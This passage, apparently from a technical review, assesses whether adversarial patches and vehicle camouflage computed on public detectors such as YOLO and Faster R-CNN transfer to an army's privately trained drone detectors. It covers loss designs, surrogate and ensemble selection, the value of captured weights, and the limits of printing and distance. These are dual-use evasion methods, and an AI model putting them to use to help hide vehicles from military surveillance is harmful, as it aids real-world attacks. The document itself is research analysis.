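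The average therefore fits the military case much better. An attacker can read in advance that CW–EOT transfers better than AutoAttack, so the more relevant average is 20%. An attacker with a good guess about the target should do somewhat better. Under CW–EOT, pairs with the same kind of pretraining averaged 27% or 33%, depending on the kind, and pairs with the same training set averaged between 21% and 37%. However, these attacks tailored a change to each picture, which a painted pattern cannot do.

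A skilled attacker could do better than 20%, because that figure is for an attacker who picks one surrogate at random. An attacker can instead compute a single pattern on several surrogates at once, without any feedback from the target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, some attacks designed to transfer did far better than these, although the targets were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The strict oracle is more useful to the army than to its adversary, because the army has the target model. It can run every attack it can think of and count the pictures for which at least one works.

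### When training images overlap

*An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (Staff, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined shared data directly. It trained detectors on different sets of images and attacked them with TOG, a method that slightly changes the whole image to disrupt a detector's boxes. According to Bayer and colleagues, the results suggest that attacks transfer better the more training data the attacker's model shares with the target. The study is relevant here because it tested detectors, while most evidence on shared parts comes from classifiers.

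Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, ran a larger experiment on ship detection. They fine-tuned each of six YOLO models, starting from public COCO weights, on every combination of three maritime datasets, which gave 42 detectors. They then used each detector as a surrogate to attack all 42 and tried to make the target report ships that were not there.

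When the surrogate and target shared some training images, the choice of surrogate architecture made a clear difference. YOLOv3-tiny, a cut-down model, performed worst, and the YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 models were generally the best. When they shared no maritime images, the group found no significant difference between architectures. Training the surrogate on more data helped only if it made overlap with the target's data more likely. Even without overlap, results depended on which of the three datasets was used to train the surrogate. An adversary without the army's footage may therefore gain more from finding suitable images than from comparing architectures.

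Three problems weaken this evidence. The researchers asked which architecture makes the best surrogate overall, not whether the surrogate should match the target. All 42 detectors also began with COCO weights, so every pair shared some data. Finally, the paper seems to have swapped the numbers of attacks with and without overlap. The design implies that 432 of the 1,764 attacks involved no overlap, but the comparison of architectures gives 432 as the number with an overlap. If this is more than an error in the text, the finding could be reversed.

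### Models with no labels in common

An attacker may be able to steer an army's detector towards a chosen answer even if it uses labels that no public model has, such as "howitzer". Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, divided 30 broad ImageNet categories between two groups of models. For example, the attacker's models might have a category for small vehicles, while the target had one for large vehicles.

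The attack has two stages. First, the attacker shows the target ordinary pictures from the surrogate's categories and notes the answers. If the target tends to call small vehicles large ones, "small vehicle" can stand in for "large vehicle". The attacker then changes a picture of something else so that its features inside the surrogates resemble those of a small vehicle. The group computed each change on two or three surrogates together, with up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, and averaged the results over several target architectures:

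| Stand-in category | Answer the attacker wanted | Any wrong answer | The wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Train | Large vehicle | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Mountain tent | Campsite | 88.9% | 59.5% |

The last row comes from a harder test, in which the surrogates were trained on ImageNet's objects and the targets on scenes from a separate collection, Places365. In the first row, an attack on the surrogates' final answers instead of their features produced the wanted answer only 6.2% of the time. This supports attacking features when the attacker doesn't know the target's labels.

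The first stage needs queries, which the army's adversary does not have. Inkawhich and colleagues note that most of the matches were intuitive enough for an attacker to guess, and that they hardly changed with the target's architecture. But guessing is risky, as the boat row shows. Boats were among the closest matches for large vehicles, yet the attack almost never produced the wanted answer. Success also varied with the object in the original picture, and in one case the attacker got the wanted answer on 84% of monkeys but only 32% of clothing. An adversary that only wants the target to make some mistake has a much easier task, since even the boat attack caused an error 60% of the time.

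### What disclosure or capture changes

If a manufacturer names the public detector inside its product, an adversary learns the architecture and can probably guess the starting weights. That helps it choose a surrogate, but its attack still has to transfer to the target. If the adversary recovers the final weights, it can compute a white-box attack and check each pattern against the real model before relying on it. It would then see the target's answers, which is the strict oracle's otherwise unrealistic assumption.

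In RAND's figures, having the target's weights raises an attack's success rate by only 2 to 10 points, so capturing a drone to get them looks barely worthwhile. Mamede and colleagues found a decisive gain, from 20% or less to nearly 100%. Their estimate is probably closer for a modern detector trained on private footage, because RAND's surrogates were so similar to the target. A single wreck with readable weights could expose every drone that uses them, and the code on the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. Even full knowledge does not guarantee success in the field. RAND's researchers had the detectors' weights in their own outdoor test and still had trouble making printed patches work.

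An army that suspects a leak can retrain, or switch to a spare model as RAND suggests. The captured file then becomes a surrogate again, and its quality depends on how the army makes the replacement. The file is a direct ancestor of the new model if engineers fine-tune the old one further, but the two only share an ancestor if engineers start again from the public weights. In the digit experiments by Zhang, Song and colleagues, attacks computed on a direct ancestor did far more damage than attacks between two models with a common ancestor. Those were small models on an easy task, but the result suggests that if an army updates a compromised detector in small steps, which takes the least effort, the captured file may remain quite useful to the adversary.

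## Do attacks pass between YOLO versions and other open detectors?

Patches usually transfer between public detectors, even from YOLO to different designs. But the damage ranges from nearly total to nearly none, depending largely on the surrogate, the model used to make the patch. Most of the tests compare public models trained on the same public images, so they are a better guide to attacks on an unmodified YOLO than on one an army has retrained.

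### How a patch hides an object

A detector scores hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes in each image, and many of them overlap the same tank. Most detectors then run a clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it. If a patch lowers the score of that one box, the next best takes its place. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, therefore attacked all the boxes together. They looked for the patch that minimises

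the average of Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)² over many images, sizes, positions and lighting conditions,

where sᵢ is the raw score of candidate box i. Detectors usually convert raw scores to confidences between 0 and 1, so that a raw score of 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes about 27%. Suppose three boxes cover a person, with raw scores of 3, 0.5 and −2. The loss is 16 + 2.25 + 0 = 18.25. The strongest box dominates, and the third adds nothing because its score is already safely low.

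Bayer and colleagues used a simpler loss that lowers only the highest score in the image. Once another box has the highest score, the next step lowers that one instead. They also used raw scores rather than confidences, which makes the search easier. When a detector is 99% confident, a small change in the raw score barely changes the confidence, so an optimiser using only the confidence would have a gradient close to zero.

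The attack lowers a different score depending on the detector. YOLOv7 gives each box an "objectness" score for whether it contains any object, and the loss uses the highest of these. YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR only score the classes, so the loss uses the highest class score. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs, one trained to propose many boxes per object and one trained to propose a single box, so that duplicate boxes don't have to be removed afterwards. Its loss adds together the highest score from each set. For every detector, Bayer and colleagues also added a penalty for abrupt colour changes and another for colours outside the valid range.

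### What YOLO versions have in common

Separate groups made many of the YOLO versions, despite the sequential numbering, and a new version does not normally start from the previous version's weights. Ultralytics released YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, researchers in Taiwan made YOLOv7 and YOLOv9, and a group at Tsinghua University made YOLOv10. The company Deci used an automated search to design YOLO-NAS.

The versions' standard weights also all come from training on COCO. Several backbones use variants of one design, which sends some features through a block of layers while the rest bypass it. Developers also reuse training tricks such as mosaic training, which stitches several photographs into one. These similarities may lead the versions to rely on the same cues, and so to share weaknesses, even if they have no weights in common.

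### The Fraunhofer test of 28 detectors

Bayer and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB computed ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 patches on every detector. The detectors were different sizes of YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, all with their official COCO weights. The group optimised the patches on INRIA Person, a dataset of photographs of people, then tested them on other INRIA images and on COCO images containing people. They centred each patch on the person's box and made it three-quarters as wide as the box's shorter side. On a box three times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 19% of the area.

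Patches often caused large drops in mAP on detectors with entirely different architectures. Within a family, patches from larger models usually transferred better than those from smaller ones. Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and these models were among the hardest to fool with patches from other families. Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. The surrogate models ranked in the same order on the COCO images, although the patches had been optimised on a different dataset.

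The advantage of large models is surprising because Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates usually worked better, although all their models were much smaller. A large YOLO may be a good surrogate because it has learned more of the cues that other detectors use, but Bayer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The poor results from YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR may also be unreliable evidence of how unusual those networks' weaknesses are. Both networks were damaged more by patches from almost every other family than by their own. An attacker with the target's weights should normally do better than one without them, so the optimisation probably worked badly on these two designs. A better attack might produce more transferable patches from them.

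All the detectors also seemed unexpectedly sensitive to a plain square of mid-grey, halfway between black and white. Bayer and colleagues tentatively blame padding. Training software often uses a similar grey to fill the space around a photograph that does not fit the required shape, or the gaps in a mosaic, so a detector may learn that grey areas contain nothing. If they are right, fine-tuning on private military footage might not remove the weakness, because the army's engineers would probably use the same software with the same padding.

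### From YOLO to Faster R-CNN and back

Wu and colleagues had already found strong transfer between families in 2019. They computed patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people and measured average precision for the class "person". The Faster R-CNN in this table has a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0.636 | 0.816 |
| Plain grey | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.656 |
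| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.402 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 0.215 | 0.107 | 0.181 |
| Computed on YOLOv3 | 0.315 | 0.200 | 0.178 |

The YOLOv2 patch did slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN than Faster R-CNN's own patch did. In the other direction, the Faster R-CNN patch left YOLOv3 with more than twice the precision that the YOLOv2 patch did. Wu and colleagues conclude that Faster R-CNN patches are "not very effective" against YOLO, which is a little harsh, since this one still did much more damage than a plain grey patch. Their description better fits a patch from an older version of Faster R-CNN, which left YOLOv3 with a precision of 0.576, not far below the 0.656 with the grey patch.

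A plain grey patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 0.322, more than half the drop caused by the YOLOv2 patch, so studies that report only the total drop can make transfer look much stronger than it is.

Patches transferred far less well in a test with a car and real cameras. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a parked car and changed the patches on them as the camera moved around it. Over a 90-degree range of views, the best patches stopped YOLOv2 from reporting a car in 80% of video frames, but the same patches worked on YOLOv3 in only 11.7%. Patches made with a different loss had the best result on YOLOv3, 13.8%, although they worked on YOLOv2 in only 41.3% of frames. None of the patches transferred to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, two relatives of Faster R-CNN.

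All these detectors were trained on COCO, so different training data cannot explain the failure. Hoory and colleagues optimised their patches on 471 frames of a single car, which did little to make the patches work in general. Even on YOLOv2, the success rate fell to 71% on one other model of car and 51% on another. The YOLOv3 result is an average across views, and the attack transferred well from behind the car but poorly from the side.

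Some of the gap probably also comes from filming real objects instead of testing digitally. When Wu and colleagues printed their patches as posters, Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector, losing only a little precision. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but the pattern transferred poorly to other detectors. So a YOLO patch that defeats Faster R-CNN in a digital test may not do so when printed.

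Later studies disagree about how much the detector's family matters. *DePatch* (2024) reports strong transfer within the YOLO series and within the R-CNN series, but weaker transfer between them. It suggests that R-CNN detectors are harder to evade because they propose many more boxes, any of which may find the person. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that patches computed on Faster R-CNN lowered other detectors' confidence by 39.1% on average in a digital test, and by 52.4% when the researchers optimised and displayed the patches in the physical world. If these are proportions of the original score, a confidence score of 90% for a car would fall to 55% in the digital test and 43% in the physical one. The detector would still report the car if its threshold were below the reduced score.

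### Newer patches and camouflage

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer with a method called TriPatch. TriPatch's loss has three main parts. The first lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", the second pushes confident boxes away from the person's true position, and the third tries to make the clean-up step delete boxes it should keep. Removing any of the three weakened the attack.

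They tested seven YOLO models, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, along with Faster R-CNN. They treated each detector's output on unpatched images as correct, so every detector started with an mAP of 1. The patches reduced mAP to 0.443 or lower on INRIA and 0.298 or lower on COCO for every combination of surrogate and target. When patches made on one of the two newest models, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, were tested on the other, mAP on INRIA fell to 0.124 in one direction and 0.257 in the other.

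The paper's text and table disagree about which axis lists the surrogates, so the direction of each transfer is unclear. This matters most for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, where the score with the patch was 0.012 in one direction and 0.443 in the other. If the table's labels are right, YOLOv2 is an excellent surrogate and Faster R-CNN a poor one, much as Wu and colleagues found. If the text is right, Faster R-CNN is the hardest detector to fool, as *DePatch* suggests. The table also has no row for a plain patch, so it does not separate transfer from the effect of covering people. The printed patches also performed well, but only at distances of up to 1.5 metres.

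*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing each optimised pattern of flat-coloured cells with a random arrangement of cells in the same colours. Neither the covered area nor the choice of colours can therefore explain any difference in their effect. The best pattern still lowered average precision by 0.51 when the researchers moved the people wearing the patterns to new backgrounds.

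The closest of these studies to a military use repaints whole vehicles. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, work at Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the study. They trained an image generator to recolour a vehicle in a photograph so that it resembles either its immediate surroundings or something common in the scene, such as grass or a building. They then trained the generator further to make a known detector treat the vehicle as background. The surrogate was either Faster R-CNN or the transformer-based ViTDet. The table gives average precision at the 0.5 overlap threshold (AP50):

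| Pictures | Surrogate | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | No camouflage | 0.856 | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.907 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | – | 0.400 | 0.302 | 0.390 |
| COCO | ViTDet | 0.385 | – | 0.344 | 0.396 |
| Overhead | No camouflage | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| Overhead | Faster R-CNN | – | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.193 |
| Overhead | ViTDet | 0.114 | – | 0.386 | 0.252 |

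Camouflage made with ViTDet lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 0.856 to 0.385, and this 47.1-percentage-point drop was the smallest on any unseen detector. Camouflage made with Faster R-CNN worked well against both YOLO models, so the weak transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO found in 2019 does not always hold.

Some of the damage comes from ordinary camouflage. When Fang and colleagues recoloured the COCO vehicles without attacking any detector, Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell by about 19 points on average, roughly two-fifths of the 47.1-point drop under attack. Both parts of the effect would help hide a tank from a drone, but only the remainder is evidence that the detectors share a weakness that an attacker can compute.

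The generator also makes a new paint scheme for each photograph, while a real vehicle has to keep one scheme from every angle. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by pasting ten vehicles into five new backgrounds each without changing their paint. The AP50 of Faster R-CNN, the detector the camouflage was designed to fool, fell from 0.995 to 0.382. They used the same detector in a physical test, projecting the camouflage onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long in a nearly dark room. All 15 test images fooled the detector. This suggests that the patterns can still work after being projected and photographed with a phone, but neither test measured transfer to an unknown detector.

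### Aerial detectors

Vehicles and aircraft seen from above occupy few pixels, which leaves little room for a patch. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, put the pattern on the ground instead. (CBA stands for Contextual Background Attack.) They printed sheets with an aircraft-shaped gap in the pattern, placed model aircraft in the gaps and photographed them from above. The targets were 20 detectors trained on DOTA, a public dataset of aerial images. These are some of the average precisions:

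| Sheet computed on | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 0.996 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.904 |
| SSD | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.271 | 0.343 |
| YOLOv5x | 0.409 | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.413 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.264 | 0.434 | 0.444 | 0.518 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.677 | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.892 |

The sheet computed on SSD left none of the other 19 detectors above 0.343. It hid the aircraft completely from Faster R-CNN, which even the sheet computed on Faster R-CNN did not do. The YOLOv2 sheet barely affected YOLOv3 or YOLOv5, although all three are from the same family. An adversary who chose a surrogate by name to attack another YOLO version would probably have picked YOLOv2 over SSD, and the attack would have failed.

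The strong results also depend on the patterns surrounding the target. When Lian and colleagues instead placed them next to the aircraft in a digital test, the five YOLOv5 models still had average precisions of 0.628 to 0.751 against the SSD pattern. An air force could paint the ground around a parked aircraft, but a moving tank would leave the painted ground behind.

### Computing one pattern against several detectors

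An adversary that can't tell which surrogate is best can use several at once, as an ensemble. In Wu and colleagues' version, the loss sums over the candidate boxes of every detector in the ensemble. The optimiser then has to find a patch that lowers all their scores, which should make the patch less likely to depend on the quirks of one model.

In practice, a change to the patch that lowers one detector's score can raise another's. For example, changing one area from green to brown might lower YOLO's score by 3 but raise RT-DETR's by 2. The total would fall by 1, so the optimiser would make the change even though it makes the patch worse against RT-DETR. Something similar happened with Wu and colleagues' ensembles. A patch computed on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together left YOLOv3 at 0.390, while a patch computed on YOLOv2 alone left it at 0.181. But when the group tested its patches on people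 in other datasets, the ensemble patches were the most effective.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, addressed both the choice of surrogates and the conflicts between them. They measured how similar the gradients of different detectors are and started with the least similar pair. They then repeatedly added the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already in the group was lowest. For example, the method would pick a candidate with similarities of 0.3 and 0.3 to the first two detectors over one with 0.6 and 0.1, because 0.3 is lower than 0.6. The final group was YOLOv3, ViTDet and two detectors with other backbones, ConvNeXt and Swin-T.

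The attack optimises the paint on a simulated car. It divides the car's surface texture into small blocks and, in each block, makes the detectors' gradients equal in length and perpendicular to each other, so that no detector's gradient cancels or outweighs another's. It gives extra weight to detectors that still find the car. The attack lowers the detectors' scores and also weakens and flattens the features that their inner layers compute from the car.

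In the simulator, the finished camouflage pushed confidence below 50% in 82% of tests on unseen convolutional detectors and 80% of tests on unseen transformers. The success rate on the four surrogates was lower, at 77%, presumably because the selection favoured detectors that are hard to attack together. Without the part of the loss that targets features, the success rate on the unseen convolutional detectors fell to 69%. On a 1:18 model car, the full attack's success rate was about ten points lower than in the simulator.

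Adding surrogates helped only if they were different enough from one another. Faster R-CNN paired with Cascade R-CNN, a close relative, transferred much less well than pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Success rose as the group grew from two detectors to four, but a fifth added very little. An adversary may therefore be able to make up for much of what it doesn't know about the army's architecture by using a handful of public models. But Liu and colleagues define success generously. They would count camouflage that reduced a detector's confidence in a vehicle to 45%, even though a drone that reports vehicles at 30% confidence would still report it.

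### Public weights and privately trained detectors

The adversary's uncertainty about the target's training data is harder to cover. Bayer and colleagues' 28 detectors were all trained on COCO, and Lian and colleagues' 20 were all trained on DOTA. The detectors that Fang and colleagues tested on overhead images had probably all been trained on similar images, since models trained only on COCO perform badly on views from directly above. In each case the surrogate was trained on the same kind of images as the target, which an adversary without the army's footage cannot count on.

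Wu and colleagues trained their own copies of several detectors and attacked them with the patches they had computed on the public weights. The YOLOv2 patch was more effective on the retrained YOLOv2, leaving it at 0.075, compared with 0.107 for the public version. But the YOLOv3 patch left the retrained YOLOv3 at 0.361, about twice the 0.178 for the public version. Retraining removed more than half of that patch's advantage over plain grey, even though the architecture was the same.

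They also attacked Faster R-CNN detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a smaller public dataset with 20 classes. Patches computed with COCO-trained surrogates still worked, and the VOC-trained detectors were less robust than the COCO-trained ones. Training a detector on different images therefore does not guarantee protection. But VOC and COCO both consist of everyday photographs, and both include people.

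The adversary may also want to hide an object for which its surrogate has no class. A patch computed for another class might still work. When Wu and colleagues tried patches on other classes in VOC, one computed to hide people reduced average precision for buses from 0.829 to 0.135, while one computed to hide buses reduced it to 0.184. They suggest that the "person" patch works on so many classes because people appear alongside most other objects. However, a plain grey patch reduced the figure for buses to 0.269, so most of the drop came from covering the bus.

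Manasut and colleagues came closer to the military case by fine-tuning YOLO models on separate maritime datasets to detect ships. But their attack changed the whole image to create false ships, so it is weak evidence of whether a patch would hide a real one. It is also uncertain whether attacks transfer to newer architectures. Bayer and colleagues tested YOLO versions only up to 10, and Yan and colleagues only up to 9, while developers can now start from YOLO11 or YOLO26.

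Transfer between public detectors is not a safe upper limit on what would work against a private one. If the army fine-tunes YOLOv8 but freezes much of the network, a patch made on the public YOLOv8 could work better against the army's detector than against YOLOv10. If the army retrains every layer on thermal video, the patch may do no more than a grey square would.

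## Do transferred patterns survive printing, distance and real cameras?

Printed patterns can still mislead a detector outdoors, but they usually lose some of their effect, and they weaken further as the camera moves away. Most of the outdoor evidence comes from researchers who had the exact detector they were attacking. The army's adversary would be attacking a model it has never seen, which would reduce the patterns' effect even more.

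### What reaches the camera

An attacker computes a patch as a grid of coloured cells. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used a grid of 200 by 160 cells, or 32,000 in all, for a patch that they printed at about 1.2 by 0.84 metres and laid on car roofs. A drone's camera records far fewer points. An object L metres wide at a distance of d metres covers

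f × L / d pixels,

where f is the focal length of the camera, measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a camera similar to one on a common DJI drone, with f = 711. Seen from directly above through that camera, the roof patch and a car 4.5 metres long would have these sizes:

| Height | Width of patch | Pixels in whole patch | Length of car |
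|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m (66 ft) | 43 pixels | 1,270 | 160 pixels |
| 30 m (100 ft) | 28 pixels | 570 | 107 pixels |
| 60 m (200 ft) | 14 pixels | 140 | 53 pixels |
| 120 m (400 ft) | 7 pixels | 35 | 27 pixels |

From 60 metres, each pixel blends the colours of more than 200 cells in the pattern on the car's roof. Detail finer than a pixel is lost, and an attack that depends on it fails. The car's outline is much coarser, so a detector may still recognise the car after the pattern has blurred.

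Printers also cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the results were on average about 46% less vivid than requested. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* shows how much colour can matter. On clothing, the best computed arrangement of coloured cells cut average precision for detecting people to 0.26, compared with 0.70 for a random arrangement. But a computed arrangement repainted in a different set of colours worked little better than a random one. Changing a single colour changed average precision by at most about 0.17. An army therefore couldn't simply repaint a computed woodland pattern for the desert. The Voronoi study was entirely digital and left printing for future work.

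A smaller range of colours doesn't always weaken an attack, though. Shrestha and colleagues computed some decals from idealised colours and others from inks they had measured. In simulation, the decals based on measured inks worked better against three of the six models that label every pixel of a scene, and worse against two of the four detectors.

Viewing angle also matters, because a roof seen from 70 degrees off the vertical appears only about a third of its full length. In the same simulation, success against one pixel-labelling model fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with success between 11% and 17%. In outdoor tests, Du and colleagues found that sun and shade made almost no difference on a grey car and a modest difference on a white one. The patches were slightly less effective when the cars were moving.

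None of these studies reports filming a printed pattern in rain or under mud. When Du and colleagues added simulated rain, fog, snow and other effects to their digital test images, the roof patches became about a tenth less effective. Mud on a tank could weaken the effect more, because it hides the pattern itself.

### How far away does a patch work?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested the effect of distance by driving a Jeep Wrangler through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and placed others along its route. They had complete knowledge of the three Faster R-CNN detectors they attacked, each trained on a different set of overhead images. Adding patches digitally to the detectors' own datasets cut detection to nearly zero. The printed patches worked at low altitude but had no effect above about 100 feet.

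Even at 100 feet, the patches did not completely hide the Jeep from the detectors in the examples RAND published. Two of the detectors drew boxes around two objects instead of one. This would count as an error in a benchmark, but a drone operator would still see that something was there. RAND's report gives no detection rates for the printed patches, so the size of the loss is unknown. The test conditions also differed from the detectors' training. No detector had a class for Jeeps, two had been trained on urban and semi-urban scenes, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

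Shrestha and colleagues measured a similar decline in simulation. They put a two-metre decal on vehicles and attacked a pixel-labelling model whose weights they had. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres, 7% from 40 to 50 metres and 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Most of the effect was gone by 40 metres, which is not far above RAND's limit.

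But printed patches can affect a detector from more than 100 feet away. Du and colleagues' patches lowered a detector's scores from 40 and 60 metres (about 130 and 200 feet). Their cameras may have captured each car in more pixels, and they computed the patches from photographs of the same street and car park where they tested them. They also measured reductions in score, which are easier to achieve than making the detector miss a vehicle.

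RAND nevertheless concludes that an adversary might need patches the size of football fields to defeat surveillance from much farther away. The arithmetic is right if the lens stays the same: a patch 1.2 metres wide at 30 metres would have to be about 300 metres wide to fill as many pixels from 25,000 feet. But through that lens a car would be less than half a pixel long, and no detector could find it. An aircraft at that height would need a much longer lens, and if that lens made the car 50 pixels long, the same 1.2-metre patch on its roof would be about 13 pixels wide. The smallest number of pixels from which the detector can recognise the vehicle is therefore a more useful measure than height, because the patch has to work when it fills only its share of those pixels.

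Distance also protects some drones better than others. A reconnaissance drone can stay high, where a patch is weak, but a strike drone has to fly towards its target, so the patch grows in its view. If the strike drone locks on while the patch is still blurred, however, its tracking software may be able to follow the target without the detector.

### Is one detection every 3.3 seconds enough?

RAND also argues that a patch could not hide a moving vehicle for long, even if it worked almost all the time. The estimate assumes that the patch defeats the detector in 99% of video frames, far better than RAND's printed patches managed. At 30 frames per second, the average time between detections would be

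1 / (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds.

RAND considers this enough for well-designed software to follow the vehicle. The average depends only on the frame rate and the 99%, but treating it as a regular gap between detections also requires assuming, as RAND does in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, a patch that works in one frame is no more likely to work in the next.

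This is unrealistic, because neighbouring frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle and distance. Suppose that the drone's view changes every ten seconds, and that the patch works throughout 99 views out of 100 and fails throughout the other. It still works in 99% of frames. The chance of seeing the vehicle at least once during a 20-second approach is very different in the two cases:

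| How failures occur | Chance of at least one detection in 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8% |
| In ten-second blocks | 1 − 0.99², or 2% |

Real failures probably fall between these extremes, but the outdoor results suggest that they cluster by vehicle and viewing angle. In Du and colleagues' car park tests, a patch cut one car's average score by 79% and another's by only 25%. Hoory and colleagues' screens fooled an unseen detector well when the camera viewed the car from behind, but poorly when it viewed the car from the side. A drone circling a vehicle might therefore miss it for several seconds and then detect it clearly for several more.

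Even if the detections were evenly spaced, software that ignores isolated detections to avoid false alarms could discard them all. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 46 metres in the 3.3 seconds between detections, which makes it hard to match one detection with the next in traffic. If the drone's computer can analyse only ten frames a second, the average gap grows to ten seconds.

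However, a 99% success rate is a very favorable assumption for the attacker. If a patch worked in 80% of frames and its failures were independent, the detector would find the vehicle six times a second. Even if the failures were tightly clustered, the vehicle would be visible for an average of 12 seconds in every minute. RAND's conclusion is therefore more convincing for the patches researchers have printed than for the nearly perfect patch in its calculation.

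### The best digital layout was not the best outdoors

Early aerial research was mostly digital. In 2020 Richard den Hollander and colleagues at TNO computed patches to hide aircraft from an aerial detector. According to Du and colleagues, the TNO team never printed the patches or photographed them from the air. Shrestha and colleagues report that the TNO patches were less effective at greater distances.

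Du and colleagues, at the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia, did print theirs. They had full access to their target, a YOLOv3 fine-tuned on overhead pictures of cars. They tried one patch on the car's roof and another layout with three narrow strips on the ground around the car. In 2026 Woo and Lee, at Incheon National University, repeated the digital part with the same kind of detector. The table gives the average reduction in the detector's score on the side street, where Du and colleagues filmed from a tenth floor:

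| Layout | Digital, Du and colleagues | Digital, Woo and Lee | Outdoors, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on roof | 71% | 73% | 66% to 80% |
| Strips around car | 81% | 86% | 25% and 57% |
| Random pattern on roof | 29% | 29% | Not tested |
| Random strips around car | 22% | 21% | Not tested |

The strips performed best in the computer tests but worst in the street tests. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors or changes of viewpoint can disrupt the strips because they depend on their position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the vehicle. The strips may also have lost more detail because they were only 20 centimetres wide, which would be less than four pixels from 40 metres through the simulated DJI-like camera.

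The roof patch lost little or no effectiveness when printed. The loss was larger in the car park, where a drone filmed from 60 metres. The digital patch reduced detection scores there by 88%, while the printed ones reduced them by 79%, 49% and 25% on three cars. At a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that originally scored 0.9 would go undetected after a 79% reduction but not after a 25% one.

Some of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park, but they did not print a random pattern for comparison.

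Woo and Lee's paper repeats the outdoor data of Du and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the outdoor result. All eleven outdoor values and the total numbers of frames match, and the table's caption cites Du and colleagues. The evidence for the reversal between the two layouts therefore comes from one experiment with three cars, only two of which carried the strips. Shrestha and colleagues nonetheless count Woo and Lee's paper as separate evidence of a gap between digital and physical attacks.

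The digital ranking also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee's strips reduced the detector's score more than the roof patch did, but the roof patch left a slightly lower mAP, 0.060 compared with 0.075. A random roof patch alone lowered mAP from 0.562 to 0.200. Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating weather while computing a patch does not help, because the resulting patches reduced the score less. However, those patches lowered mAP more in all six of their comparisons.

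### What a test on toy vehicles can establish

Shrestha and colleagues tried to measure the physical loss directly. They printed decals, put them on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. A toy photographed up close can stand in for a full-size vehicle seen from a drone, because scaling down the vehicle and the distance together keeps the number of pixels on the vehicle the same. In 21 pairs of photographs taken at distances equivalent to heights within the simulated range, the decal never hid the vehicle.

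Zero successes do not mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

(1 − p)²¹.

This chance is 5% when p is 13.3%, so Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3% as an upper limit with 95% confidence. The 12.1% success rate that they cite from their simulation is below this limit, so the experiment cannot show that printing made the decals less effective.

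The upper limit is probably too low because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, so they were not fully independent. RAND's 3.3 seconds is too short for much the same reason. If each position counts as one attempt, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

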